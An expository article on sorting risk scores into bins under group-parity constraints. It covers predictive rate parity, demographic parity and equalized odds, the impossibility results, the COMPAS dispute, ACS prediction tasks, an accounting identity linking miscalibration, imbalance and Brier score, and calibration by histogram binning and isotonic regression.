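# Sorting risk scores into bins under group-parity constraints: methods and the cost in accuracy

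## Risk scores, bins and the parities asked of them

A risk score is a model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that a person has some outcome, such as a disease or a new arrest. Many systems sort these scores into a few ordered categories, called bins, and show the decision-maker only the bin. If a model scores a defendant at 0.58, and between 70 and 80 percent of a reference population scores lower, the defendant falls into the eighth of ten equal-sized bins, or deciles, and the judge sees an 8.

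Courts in the United States use bins of this kind. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending, gives scores from 1 to 10, and bail is among the decisions that rest on them (Benger and Ligett, 2026, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*). Doctors and advertising platforms also use probability estimates about individuals. In most such settings the score is only one input to a larger decision (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*), so the person using it has to know what a bin means. If an 8 means a 70 percent chance of rearrest in one racial group and a 50 percent chance in another, a judge who treats every 8 alike misjudges the risk for at least one group.

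Post-processing methods leave the trained model unchanged and move some people between bins so that each bin means the same thing in every group. There are several definitions of what should be equal across groups, and they conflict.

### Definitions over bins

The definitions can all be computed from counts. Here $N_b^{[g]}$ is the number of people of group $g$ in bin $b$, $N_{b+}^{[g]}$ is how many of them have the outcome, and $N_{b-}^{[g]}$ is how many do not. Without the $b$, these symbols are totals for the whole group. The counts below are invented and cover two groups of 1,000 people each.

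| Bin | Group 1: people | Group 1: with outcome | Group 2: people | Group 2: with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 20 | 500 | 50 |
| Medium | 400 | 160 | 400 | 160 |
| High | 400 | 280 | 100 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 460 | 1,000 | 280 |

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members who have the outcome, $\pi^{[g]} = N_+^{[g]}/N^{[g]}$. Here it is 46 percent in group 1 and 28 percent in group 2.

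*Group calibration* ties each bin to a number. Kleinberg and colleagues attach to bin $b$ a score $v_b$, meant as the probability for everyone in the bin, and require that in every group

$$\frac{N_{b+}^{[g]}}{N_b^{[g]}} = v_b .$$

The invented bins pass this test if their scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. *Predictive rate parity* drops the number and compares the groups only with each other:

$$\left|\frac{N_{b+}^{[1]}}{N_b^{[1]}}-\frac{N_{b+}^{[2]}}{N_b^{[2]}}\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every bin } b,$$

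where the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the constraint allows. The invented bins satisfy it exactly. Had someone labelled them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, calibration would fail and predictive rate parity would still hold. That is the whole difference between the two conditions: Benger and Ligett note that group calibration implies equal outcome rates at each score, and that the converse holds once one relabels the scores.

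*Demographic parity* ignores outcomes and asks that each group have the same share of its members in each bin:

$$\left|\frac{N_b^{[1]}}{N^{[1]}}-\frac{N_b^{[2]}}{N^{[2]}}\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every bin } b.$$

The example breaks it badly, with 40 percent of group 1 in the high bin against 10 percent of group 2. *Equalized odds* makes the same comparison separately among people with the outcome and people without it:

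$$\left|\frac{N_{b+}^{[1]}}{N_+^{[1]}}-\frac{N_{b+}^{[2]}}{N_+^{[2]}}\right| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\frac{N_{b-}^{[1]}}{N_-^{[1]}}-\frac{N_{b-}^{[2]}}{N_-^{[2]}}\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every bin } b.$$

The high bin contains 61 percent of the 460 people in group 1 who have the outcome, but only 25 percent of the 280 in group 2. Kleinberg and colleagues use a looser condition than equalized odds, which they call balance. It requires people with the outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people without it. Exact equalized odds implies balance, because groups with identical distributions over the bins have identical averages, but balance does not imply equalized odds. In the example, the average score of people with the outcome is 0.57 in group 1 and 0.42 in group 2.

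The inequalities follow *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022), which applies each constraint to every bin. Each constraint therefore limits the worst-bin gap, the largest difference in any single bin. For the invented counts, this gap is 0 for predictive rate parity, 0.30 for demographic parity and 0.36 for equalized odds. Hsu and colleagues found no identical definition in earlier work, so a violation reported elsewhere under the same name may be measured differently, such as by an average over bins. With more than two groups, the constraints apply to every pair. Predictive rate parity also requires at least one member of each group in every bin, since a group with no members in a bin has no outcome rate to compare.

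None of the three parities guarantees that the bins are in order. Two groups could share outcome rates of 40, 10 and 70 percent in the low, medium and high bins and meet predictive rate parity perfectly. The *rank-order constraint* rules this out by requiring, within each group, that a higher bin have at least as high an outcome rate as the bin below it:

$$\frac{N_{b+}^{[g]}}{N_b^{[g]}} \le \frac{N_{(b+1)+}^{[g]}}{N_{b+1}^{[g]}} .$$

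With only two bins, selected and rejected, predictive rate parity becomes *predictive parity*, which requires that the outcome rate among the selected be the same in every group, and that the outcome rate among the rejected also be the same in every group. Benger and Ligett warn that some authors use the term for the condition on the selected alone, which is weaker.

### Measures of what a re-sorting loses

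Putting everyone into one bin satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly but gives the judge no information about individual risk. Any re-sorting therefore needs a measure of how much predictive value remains, and three such measures are common.

*Accuracy* is the share of people for whom a yes-or-no prediction is right. In the invented example, predicting yes for the high bin and no otherwise gives an accuracy of 73 percent. Predicting no for everyone would give 63 percent, so accuracy means little without that comparison.

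*AUC* is the chance that a random person with the outcome ranks above a random person without it, ties counting half. Over bins,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_b N_{b+}\Big(\sum_{b'<b} N_{b'-} + \tfrac12 N_{b-}\Big),$$

which comes to 0.77 for the two invented groups together; 0.5 would be a coin toss. Two people in the same bin always tie, so coarse bins lose some AUC before any fairness constraint applies.

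AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though the halved scores badly understate the risk. The *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome (0 or 1), does change, and lower values are better. In the example, bin scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 give a Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.23 for giving everyone the overall rate of 37 percent.

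### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner, which argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, its main complaint was that Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled higher risk, and white defendants more likely to be wrongly labelled lower risk.

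Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded the same year with a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan that defended the tool on the basis of predictive parity. At a given score, similar shares of Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. Other analysts objected to ProPublica's method, but the disagreement does not depend on their objections. ProPublica measured something close to equalized odds and Northpointe something close to group calibration, and a tool can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

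The invented table shows the same pattern. People in the same bin reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Yet if "high" counts as a prediction of reoffending, 22 percent of the people in group 1 who do not reoffend are labeled high, against 4 percent in group 2. Among those who do reoffend, 39 percent of group 1 are not labeled high, against 75 percent of group 2. These differences follow from the groups' different base rates.

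### Why the parities conflict

The reason takes a few lines for a yes-or-no rule. Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $\pi$. Let the rule select a share $t$ of those who have the outcome (the true positive rate) and a share $f$ of those who do not (the false positive rate). It then selects $n\pi t$ people with the outcome and $n(1-\pi)f$ without it. If $p$ is the outcome rate among the selected, dividing one count by the other gives

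$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{t}{f} .$$

If two groups have the same $p$, $t$ and $f$, with $t$ and $f$ above zero, they must also have the same $\pi/(1-\pi)$ and therefore the same base rate. So when base rates differ, at least one of $p$, $t$ and $f$ must differ too. In the example, the left side is 70/30, or 2.33, for both groups. Group 1 has base-rate odds of 0.85, so its $t/f$ must be 2.7, while group 2 has odds of 0.39, so its $t/f$ must be 6.

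Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in 2017, in a study of recidivism tools. As Hsu and colleagues state the result, a yes-or-no predictor cannot satisfy both predictive rate parity and equalized odds unless base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly, meaning that $f$ is zero and the rule misses nobody.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equal $t$ and $f$ when base rates differ. The rule selects a share $\pi t + (1-\pi)f$ of each group, so the shares differ unless $t = f$, in which case selection doesn't depend on the outcome. Benger and Ligett derive a similar conflict between demographic and predictive parity from the identity $\pi = \mu p + (1-\mu)q$, where $\mu$ is the share selected and $p$ and $q$ are the outcome rates among the selected and the rejected. If $p$ and $q$ are equal across groups and $p > q$, a group with a higher base rate must have a higher $\mu$.

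Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any number of bins, scores can be calibrated within both groups and balanced for people with and without the outcome only if prediction is perfect or the groups' base rates are equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including by human judgement, and even to a rule that has the true probability for every combination of recorded features. Better modelling of the same features therefore cannot remove the conflict between these conditions. A companion theorem shows that bins can come within $\varepsilon$ of meeting all the conditions only if the data are close to one of the two special cases, and the allowed distance from those cases shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$.

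Hsu and colleagues try to determine how much room a realistic tolerance leaves, using MFOpt, their optimization method for re-sorting binned scores. They also suggest that their definitions, which count people instead of averaging scores, escape the strict trade-off. This cannot be right for exact parity, because the odds formula applies to each bin separately, with $t$ and $f$ as the shares of each class that land in the bin. Equal outcome rates and equal shares in every bin again force equal base rates unless each bin holds only one class, so any room comes from the tolerance.

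### The two data sources

"COMPAS" refers to both the tool and a dataset that ProPublica compiled to study it. The dataset covers people who received a COMPAS score in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the usual task is to predict whether a person reoffends within two years. ProPublica's two-year file has 7,214 records. Machine-learning researchers often ignore the tool's own scores and fit a new model to the records, so a result "on COMPAS" may not apply to the commercial product. Hsu and colleagues fit a new model in this way, using ethnicity as the group and a preprocessed copy of the data from AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit.

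The American Community Survey (ACS) is far larger. The US Census Bureau sends it to about 3.5 million households a year, and federal law requires them to answer. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) turned its public records into prediction tasks to replace UCI Adult, a 1994 income dataset that more than 300 fairness papers had used. They released the tasks in the Python package folktables. The table lists the five tasks, using the 2018 national sample. Its last two columns compare the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome with that of gradient-boosted decision trees, a strong standard method for tabular data.

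| Task | Who is in it | Outcome | Records | Constant guess | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | over 16, working, income of at least 100 dollars | income above 50,000 dollars | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | under 65, income below 30,000 dollars | public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | aged 18 to 35 | same address as a year earlier | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
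| ACSEmployment | aged 16 to 90 | in work | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | over 16, in work | commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The tasks are still standard. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, evaluates on the same five. Row counts can differ between papers, though. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) lists 2.3 million rows for ACSEmployment, about 900,000 fewer than Ding and colleagues do for the same survey year. The data are also divided by state and year, and results on one slice may not hold on another. Both COMPAS and the ACS tasks are flawed as evidence about fairness, and these flaws matter most when checking a finished set of bins.

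Hsu and colleagues report results for both an "ACS Coverage" and an "ACS Insurance" task, which are easy to confuse. The coverage task is ACSPublicCoverage, which predicts whether a person has public insurance. Its filters keep low-income people below the usual age for Medicare, the federal programme for older Americans. IPUMS USA, an archive of census and survey data, gives the Census Bureau's classification, which counts Medicare, Medicaid (for people on low incomes) and Veterans Affairs insurance as public, but not care from the Indian Health Service. Someone insured only through an employer is therefore a negative case. *One Model Many Scores* (2023), a study of how design choices alter fairness results, also follows the bureau's guidance. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* describes the task as "health insurance coverage prediction", which could suggest that it predicts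 whether a person has any insurance.

The insurance task is not in the 2021 paper's list. Its label in the folktables package appears to be a single variable, HINS2, which, judging by the title of IPUMS USA's *Insurance purchased directly from an insurance company*, records whether a person bought insurance directly from an insurer. If so, people whose only plan is through an employer are negative cases, as they are in the coverage task, and so are people whose only cover is Medicaid. A high bin in the insurance task would mean "probably buys a policy directly", while a high bin in the coverage task means "probably has public insurance". Neither task predicts whether a person has any insurance at all, so a low bin in either is no sign that a person lacks cover. The survey could support a task that does, as the name "insurance" suggests, because its questionnaire, reproduced in the World Bank's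 *Any health insurance coverage (US2015A_HCOVANY)*, asks for a yes or no on each of eight types of coverage.

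## Choosing which parity to require

The right parity depends partly on what happens to the people in each bin. A high COMPAS decile can count against a defendant at a bail hearing, so errors harm people wrongly placed in a high decile. An agency using a model like the one for ACSPublicCoverage might instead offer people in the high bin help with enrolment, and people wrongly placed in the low bin would miss that help.

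### Whom each parity protects and whom it can hurt

Under predictive rate parity, people in the same bin have the same outcome rate whichever group they belong to. If the rates differ, a decision-maker who knows this has a clear incentive to treat the groups differently, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) calls this statistical discrimination, meaning the use of group membership as a cue to risk.

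Predictive rate parity gives weaker protection than it appears to. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that scores applicants by zip code alone. If Black and white applicants in the same zip code default equally often, the score means the same for both. The bank can still refuse nearly every Black applicant who lives in a high-default area, including those with good incomes and credit records. With coarse bins, a designer can similarly set different cut-offs for two groups and still obtain equal outcome rates in the low, medium and high bins, even though some members of one group land in the high bin while equally risky members of the other do not. Using the same cut-offs for both groups usually violates predictive rate parity, even when the scores are accurate, because the two groups' scores are distributed differently within each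 bin. Enforcing parity therefore tends to require treating some equally risky people differently.

Equalized odds requires that people with the same outcome have the same chance of landing in a given bin, whatever their group. For example, defendants who would not reoffend must be equally likely to land in the high bin in every group. An appendix table in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives the treatment of illness as an example of where equalized odds is appropriate, since missed cases and false alarms both do harm there. But the designer doesn't know the outcomes when assigning bins, so can equalize these rates only by moving whole ranges of scores between bins.

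Corbett-Davies and Goel use a model of violent rearrest, fitted to the Broward County data, to show what is lost by equalizing false positive rates. In those data, police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining everyone above 25 percent risk. Under that trade-off, the best thresholds that equalize false positive rates are 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. The paper's text gives the lower threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because the group with more high-risk members needs the higher threshold and the paper concludes that white defendants face the stricter rule. White defendants at 20 percent risk are therefore detained while Black defendants at 30 percent are released, and if most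 victims live in the defendant's own community, Black communities bear the resulting crime.

Making predictions worse for one group can also equalize false positive rates. In the same data the AUC is 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the higher false positive rate among Black defendants does not come from poorer information about them. Corbett-Davies and Goel average the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together, and the false positive rates become equal when the AUC for Black defendants has dropped to 0.57. The Black defendants still detained are then not the riskiest ones. A policy that harms a group can also lower its false positive rate. If police began arresting many more low-risk Black people for minor drug offences, and courts released them all, the rate would drop because its denominator, the number of non-reoffenders, would grow.

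Demographic parity protects access without relying on the recorded outcome, which is its main attraction where that record is suspect. The table in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* justifies it for hiring, lending and access to education when past data are probably prejudiced and nobody agrees on the ground truth. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that demographic parity is equivalent to demographic representativity, a measure that some legal frameworks recommend. Kleinberg and colleagues consider demographic parity often neither feasible nor desirable for risk assessment.

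Requiring equal selection rates can hurt both groups when the outcome is measured reliably. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the 2018 paper, uses diabetes screening as an example. At a recommended threshold of 1.5 percent risk, 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans qualify for screening. Thresholds of 2.2 percent for Asian patients and 1 percent for white patients would bring both groups to 75 percent, but some Asian patients at real risk would then miss a test, and some low-risk white patients would be tested unnecessarily.

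In lending, a parity requirement can later harm the group it is meant to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose borrowers gain credit score when they repay and lose it when they default. Requiring equal lending rates can lead the bank to lend to so many low-scoring members of the disadvantaged group that the group's average score falls. Requiring equal true positive rates can also lower the average, although in some settings only equal lending rates do. Under a mild assumption, the bank's unconstrained profit-maximizing rule never lowers it. In the model, a refused loan does not harm the applicant, which favours that rule. Liu and colleagues also find that parity requirements cause harm in a narrower range of cases if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

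*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules after each has changed the population it acts on. When a rule aims to reduce the worse-off group's losses without lowering anyone's acceptance rate, putting more weight on fairness can also leave the lender better off. This happens if the lender later loses less on disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point by accepting them than by rejecting them. But when the lender's loss is measured by accuracy, it can fall because applicants become less qualified and therefore easier to predict, so the lender's gain doesn't necessarily benefit borrowers.

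### How the parities trade off

When base rates differ between groups, no two of these parities can hold exactly at once, except in degenerate cases. If they only need to hold within a tolerance, a designer can choose how much of one to give up for another.

For demographic parity and equalized odds, simple counting gives the answer. Let $s_g$ be the share of group $g$ in some bin, and let $t_g$ and $f_g$ be the shares of its members with and without the outcome who land there. Since $s_g = \pi_g t_g + (1-\pi_g) f_g$, subtracting one group from the other gives

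$$s_2 - s_1 = \pi_2 (t_2 - t_1) + (1-\pi_2)(f_2 - f_1) + (\pi_2 - \pi_1)(t_1 - f_1).$$

A general result in *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) implies that when both equalized-odds gaps are zero, the demographic gap equals the difference in base rates times the predictive signal. The predictive signal is the rate at which people with the outcome fall in the bin minus the rate for people without it. Keeping signal under equalized odds therefore produces a demographic gap proportional to the base-rate difference, and this gap is small when the groups have similar base rates.

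Elzayn and Goldin's identity does the same for group calibration and balance, and it brings accuracy into the account. It applies to a score that is calibrated overall: among everyone with score $z$, both groups together, a share $z$ has the outcome. Any set of bins meets this condition if each bin's score is the outcome rate of all the people in it. Let $Y$ be 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for the rest, and let $G$ be 1 for group 2 and 0 for group 1. There are two kinds of gap:

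$$\delta_C(z) = E[Y \mid z, G{=}1] - E[Y \mid z, G{=}0], \qquad \delta_B(y) = E[Z \mid y, G{=}1] - E[Z \mid y, G{=}0].$$

The miscalibration gap $\delta_C(z)$ is the difference in outcome rates within a bin, the quantity that predictive rate parity limits. The imbalance gap $\delta_B(y)$ is the difference in average score among people with the same outcome. The identity is

$$\sum_z w_z\,\delta_C(z) + \sum_{y} w_y\,\delta_B(y) = \text{Brier} \times \big(P(G{=}1 \mid Y{=}1) - P(G{=}1 \mid Y{=}0)\big).$$

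The bracket on the right is group 2's share of people with the outcome minus its share of people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the whole right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

Each weight is the fraction of the population in the cell (a bin, or an outcome class) times $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is group 2's share of that cell. This factor peaks at 0.25 when the groups are equally represented and is zero when only one group is present. In a population of 2,000, a bin of 100 people with only five from group 1 has a weight of $0.05 \times 0.0475$, or about 0.0024, so even a gap of 0.40 adds less than 0.001 to the sum. A worst-bin constraint counts the full 0.40.

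The proof uses the law of total covariance. When a population is split into cells, the covariance of two variables is the average covariance within the cells plus the covariance of the cell averages. Because $G$ is 0 or 1, its covariance with $Y$ within a cell is $q(1-q)$ times the difference in average $Y$ between the groups. The weighted sums in the identity are therefore average within-cell covariances, denoted $\delta_C$ and $\delta_B$.

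Splitting $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G)$ by score gives the first equation below, because the average of $Y$ at score $z$ is $z$. Splitting $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,G)$ by outcome gives the second.

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G) = \delta_C + \mathrm{Cov}(Z,G)$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,G) = \delta_B + \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[Z\mid Y],\, E[G\mid Y]\big)$$

Since $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G)$ also equals $\mathrm{Cov}(Y, E[G \mid Y])$, putting the two together yields

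$$\delta_C + \delta_B = \mathrm{Cov}\big(Y - E[Z \mid Y],\; E[G \mid Y]\big).$$

Both quantities in the last covariance take only two values, one for each outcome, so the covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ times the product of their differences between outcomes. One difference is the bracket in the identity. The other is $1-(m_1-m_0)$, where $m_y$ is the average score of people with outcome $y$. Under calibration, $m_1-m_0$ equals $\mathrm{Var}(Z)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ and the Brier score equals $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, so the covariance is the Brier score times the bracket.

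The first equation in the proof also bears on demographic parity. If $r$ is group 2's share of the population, dividing by $r(1-r)$ gives

$$\text{gap in average score} = \text{gap in base rates} - \frac{\delta_C}{r(1-r)}.$$

Reducing a positive $\delta_C$ therefore widens the gap in average score, at a fixed rate, however accurate the model is.

The sums on the left of the identity are signed, so opposite gaps cancel. Suppose group 2's outcome rate is 0.10 higher than group 1's in a bin with weight 0.075, and 0.1125 lower in a bin with weight 0.0667. The contributions are 0.0075 and −0.0075, so miscalibration is zero even though the groups' outcome rates differ in both bins. Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable, and they suggest that anyone who cares about the largest gap, or the sum of absolute gaps, should minimize that quantity directly, with the identity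 as a constraint. In post-processing, the identity therefore cannot replace a worst-bin tolerance.

### The identity on COMPAS

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the AIF360 copy of the COMPAS data, predicting two-year recidivism for Black and white defendants without using race as a feature. They trained logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting, starting with one feature and adding more in the order they appear in the dataset. They then recalibrated each model with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from scores to outcome rates, and sorted the scores into 20 equal-sized bins.

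The measured total of miscalibration and imbalance closely followed the predicted line for all four types of model. This is a weak test because the identity is a theorem, so only sampling error, imperfect calibration and binning could cause deviations. The composition of the total is more informative. As features were added and the Brier score fell, the total fell fairly steadily, but the split between miscalibration and imbalance shifted, some components changed sign, and not every gap shrank.

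In a second experiment they applied fairness methods from the toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn, including reweighted training data, training under parity constraints and post-processing for equalized odds. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other and to lose accuracy, which enlarged the total. Likewise, in a logistic regression with a penalty on imbalance, increasing the penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and the total. When the penalty covered only people who reoffend, imbalance among those who do not reversed sign. Results on income, credit and bank-marketing data were broadly similar, although on some of these datasets penalizing imbalance in only one class reduced it in both.

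### One move between bins

A small example shows the trade at the level of single bins. Each group has 1,000 people.

| Bin | Group 1: people | Group 1: with outcome | Group 2: people | Group 2: with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 75 (15%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Medium | 300 | 105 (35%) | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| High | 200 | 120 (60%) | 400 | 255 (63.75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 450 (45%) |

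The largest difference in outcome rate is 0.10, in the medium bin. We can shrink it by moving 100 of the 300 people in group 2's low bin, chosen at random, to the medium bin. If 20 of them have the outcome, as expected from a random draw, group 2 then has 200 people with 40 outcomes in the low bin and 400 people with 155 outcomes in the medium bin. Its medium rate drops to 38.75 percent, and its low rate stays at 20 percent. Group 2's bins are still in order, so the move satisfies the rank-order constraint. The high bin does not change. The next table gives the absolute gaps between the groups.

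| Gap between groups | Low, before | Low, after | Medium, before | Medium, after | High, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate (predictive rate parity) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| Share of the group (demographic parity) | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Share of people with the outcome (equalized odds) | 0.117 | 0.161 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.167 |
| Share of people without the outcome (equalized odds) | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.021 | 0.167 | 0.149 |

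The worst gap in outcome rates halves, from 0.10 to 0.05, but falls no further because the low bin now has the largest gap. The worst demographic gap rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and the worst equalized-odds gap from 0.171 to 0.316. The 0.316 is the gap between groups in the share of people without the outcome who are placed in the low bin. People without the outcome make up 80 of the 100 people moved, and if a medium label brings closer supervision, improving parity in outcome rates subjects these 80 to it.

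The move lowers AUC from 0.719 to 0.714. Before it, the low, medium and high bins hold 135, 240 and 375 people with the outcome and 665, 360 and 225 without it, counting both groups together, so AUC is $674{,}250 / 937{,}500$. Afterwards the counts are 115, 260 and 375 with the outcome and 585, 440 and 225 without it, and the numerator drops to 669,500. The effect on accuracy depends on the decision rule. If a judge acts only on the high bin, accuracy stays at 70 percent because nobody moved into or out of that bin. If the judge acts on both the medium and high bins, accuracy falls from 64 to 61 percent.

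For the identity, each bin's score is the outcome rate of all its members. The scores are 0.169, 0.400 and 0.625 before the move, and 0.164, 0.371 and 0.625 after it. The Brier score rises from 0.1984 to 0.2001. Group 2 makes up 450 of the 750 people with the outcome and 550 of the 1,250 without it, so the bracket is $0.60 - 0.44 = 0.16$ in both cases.

| Term in the identity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
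| Miscalibration, low bin | 0.0047 | 0.0036 |
| Miscalibration, medium bin | 0.0075 | 0.0032 |
| Miscalibration, high bin | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| *Miscalibration, sum* | 0.0147 | 0.0093 |
| Imbalance, people with the outcome | 0.0058 | 0.0068 |
| Imbalance, people without the outcome | 0.0113 | 0.0159 |
| *Imbalance, sum* | 0.0171 | 0.0227 |
| Total = Brier score × 0.16 | 0.0317 | 0.0320 |

The rounded sums appear to be off by one digit because the unrounded total before the move is 0.03175. As a check on one entry, the medium bin first holds 600 of the 2,000 people, half from each group. Its weight is therefore $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$, and its gap of 0.10 adds 0.0075 to the total. After the move, the bin holds 700 people, 400 of them from group 2. Its weight rises to 0.0857, but its gap falls to 0.0375, so it adds only 0.0032.

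The low bin's gap is still 0.05, but its contribution falls because fewer members of group 2 remain there, which lowers its weight from 0.094 to 0.071. Imbalance grows mostly among people without the outcome. Group 2's average score among them rises from 0.358 to 0.378 because 80 of the group's members moved up to the medium bin. Group 1's falls from 0.285 to 0.275, though none of its members moved, because the newcomers lowered the medium bin's score. The gap in average score over all members widens from 0.091 to 0.113, as follows from its formula.

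### When accuracy and parity conflict

The move in the example reduced accuracy because it put people into a bin whose score was further from their outcome rate. Moving people whose outcome rate is $r$ from a bin with score $a$ to a higher bin with score $b$ changes their mean squared error by $(b-a)(a+b-2r)$. The error falls only when $r$ is above the midpoint of $a$ and $b$. In the example, the midpoint between the low and medium bins' scores was 0.284, and the people moved had a rate of 0.20.

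When a group's members are in the wrong bin, moving them to the right one improves both predictive rate parity and accuracy. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues find that women with a score of seven reoffend about 55 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for men with the same score. Women at seven reoffend about as often as men at five, so lowering women's scores by roughly two points would bring the meaning of each score closer together for the two sexes and improve the predictions. Parity and accuracy conflict once such errors are corrected and the remaining gaps come from how people of different risk are mixed within the bins. Closing those gaps means moving people to bins that fit them less well, unless new information can tell them apart.

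New information can improve accuracy and parity at once. Suppose a new source revealed the true outcome for a random 40 percent of each group in the example, and the designer put those people in the high or low bin accordingly. The Brier score would fall from 0.198 to 0.134 and AUC would rise to 0.856. Miscalibration would fall to 0.0054 and imbalance to 0.0160. The worst demographic gap would shrink from 0.20 to 0.18 and the worst equalized-odds gap from 0.171 to 0.102. But the worst gap in outcome rates would stay at 0.10, because the people left in the medium bin are a random remainder with the same rates as before. With outcomes known for only 20 percent, the total of miscalibration and imbalance would still fall, to 0.0271, but imbalance would rise slightly, to 0.0178. Greater accuracy guarantees a smaller total but doesn't guarantee that every gap shrinks, so a designer with a tolerance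 for a particular gap still has to check it.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy and fairness can improve together in property-tax assessment, using 26 million home sales from 95 percent of US counties. Assessors with little information about each home tend to estimate values too close to the local average, which overtaxes cheap homes and undertaxes expensive ones. In simulated assessment models, adding property features usually improved accuracy, and the gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99 percent of the time. This result is empirical and does not follow from the identity, because the models predict a price. Elzayn and Goldin show that when an outcome can take more than two values, a more accurate model can have a larger unfairness total.

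More accurate predictions help least with demographic parity. In this example, a perfect predictor would close every calibration and equalized-odds gap, but it would still put 45 percent of group 2 and 30 percent of group 1 in the upper bin. A designer who wants a demographic gap below 0.15 would have to give up accuracy, even starting from perfect predictions.

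## Calibrating the scores and setting the number of bins

Overestimating or underestimating one group's risk reduces both accuracy and parity, so designers calibrate the scores before sorting people into bins. They replace each raw score with the outcome rate among people in the same group with similar scores. They then choose the number of bins for the calibrated scores, and a poor choice can undo much of the gain from calibration.

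### Calibrating each group on its own

Applying any standard calibration method to each group separately can produce predictive rate parity. DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023) treat this as an established remedy in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* and note that most earlier work on repairing violations of predictive parity relied on calibration.

*Histogram binning* is the simplest such method. The designer sorts one group's records by raw score and cuts them into bins with equal numbers of people. Each bin's outcome rate becomes the new score for everyone in it, including new people whose raw scores fall into that bin. The designer repeats this for each group, with separate cuts. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) specifies that the cuts must not depend on the outcomes. Otherwise a designer could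 draw a bin around a chance cluster of positive outcomes and mistake it for a high underlying rate.

*Isotonic regression* determines the bins from the data. It finds the new scores that are closest to the outcomes in squared error, provided that a higher raw score never gets a lower new score. The usual algorithm starts with the lowest raw score and moves up. Whenever a set of people has a lower outcome rate than the set before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their combined rate. It then compares the merged set with the one before it, because the merged rate may now be the lower of the two.

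The invented example below has 20 people from each group at each of five raw scores.

| Raw score | Group 1: with outcome | Group 1: histogram binning | Group 1: isotonic | Group 2: with outcome | Group 2: both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.283 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.283 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.283 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 13 | 0.65 |

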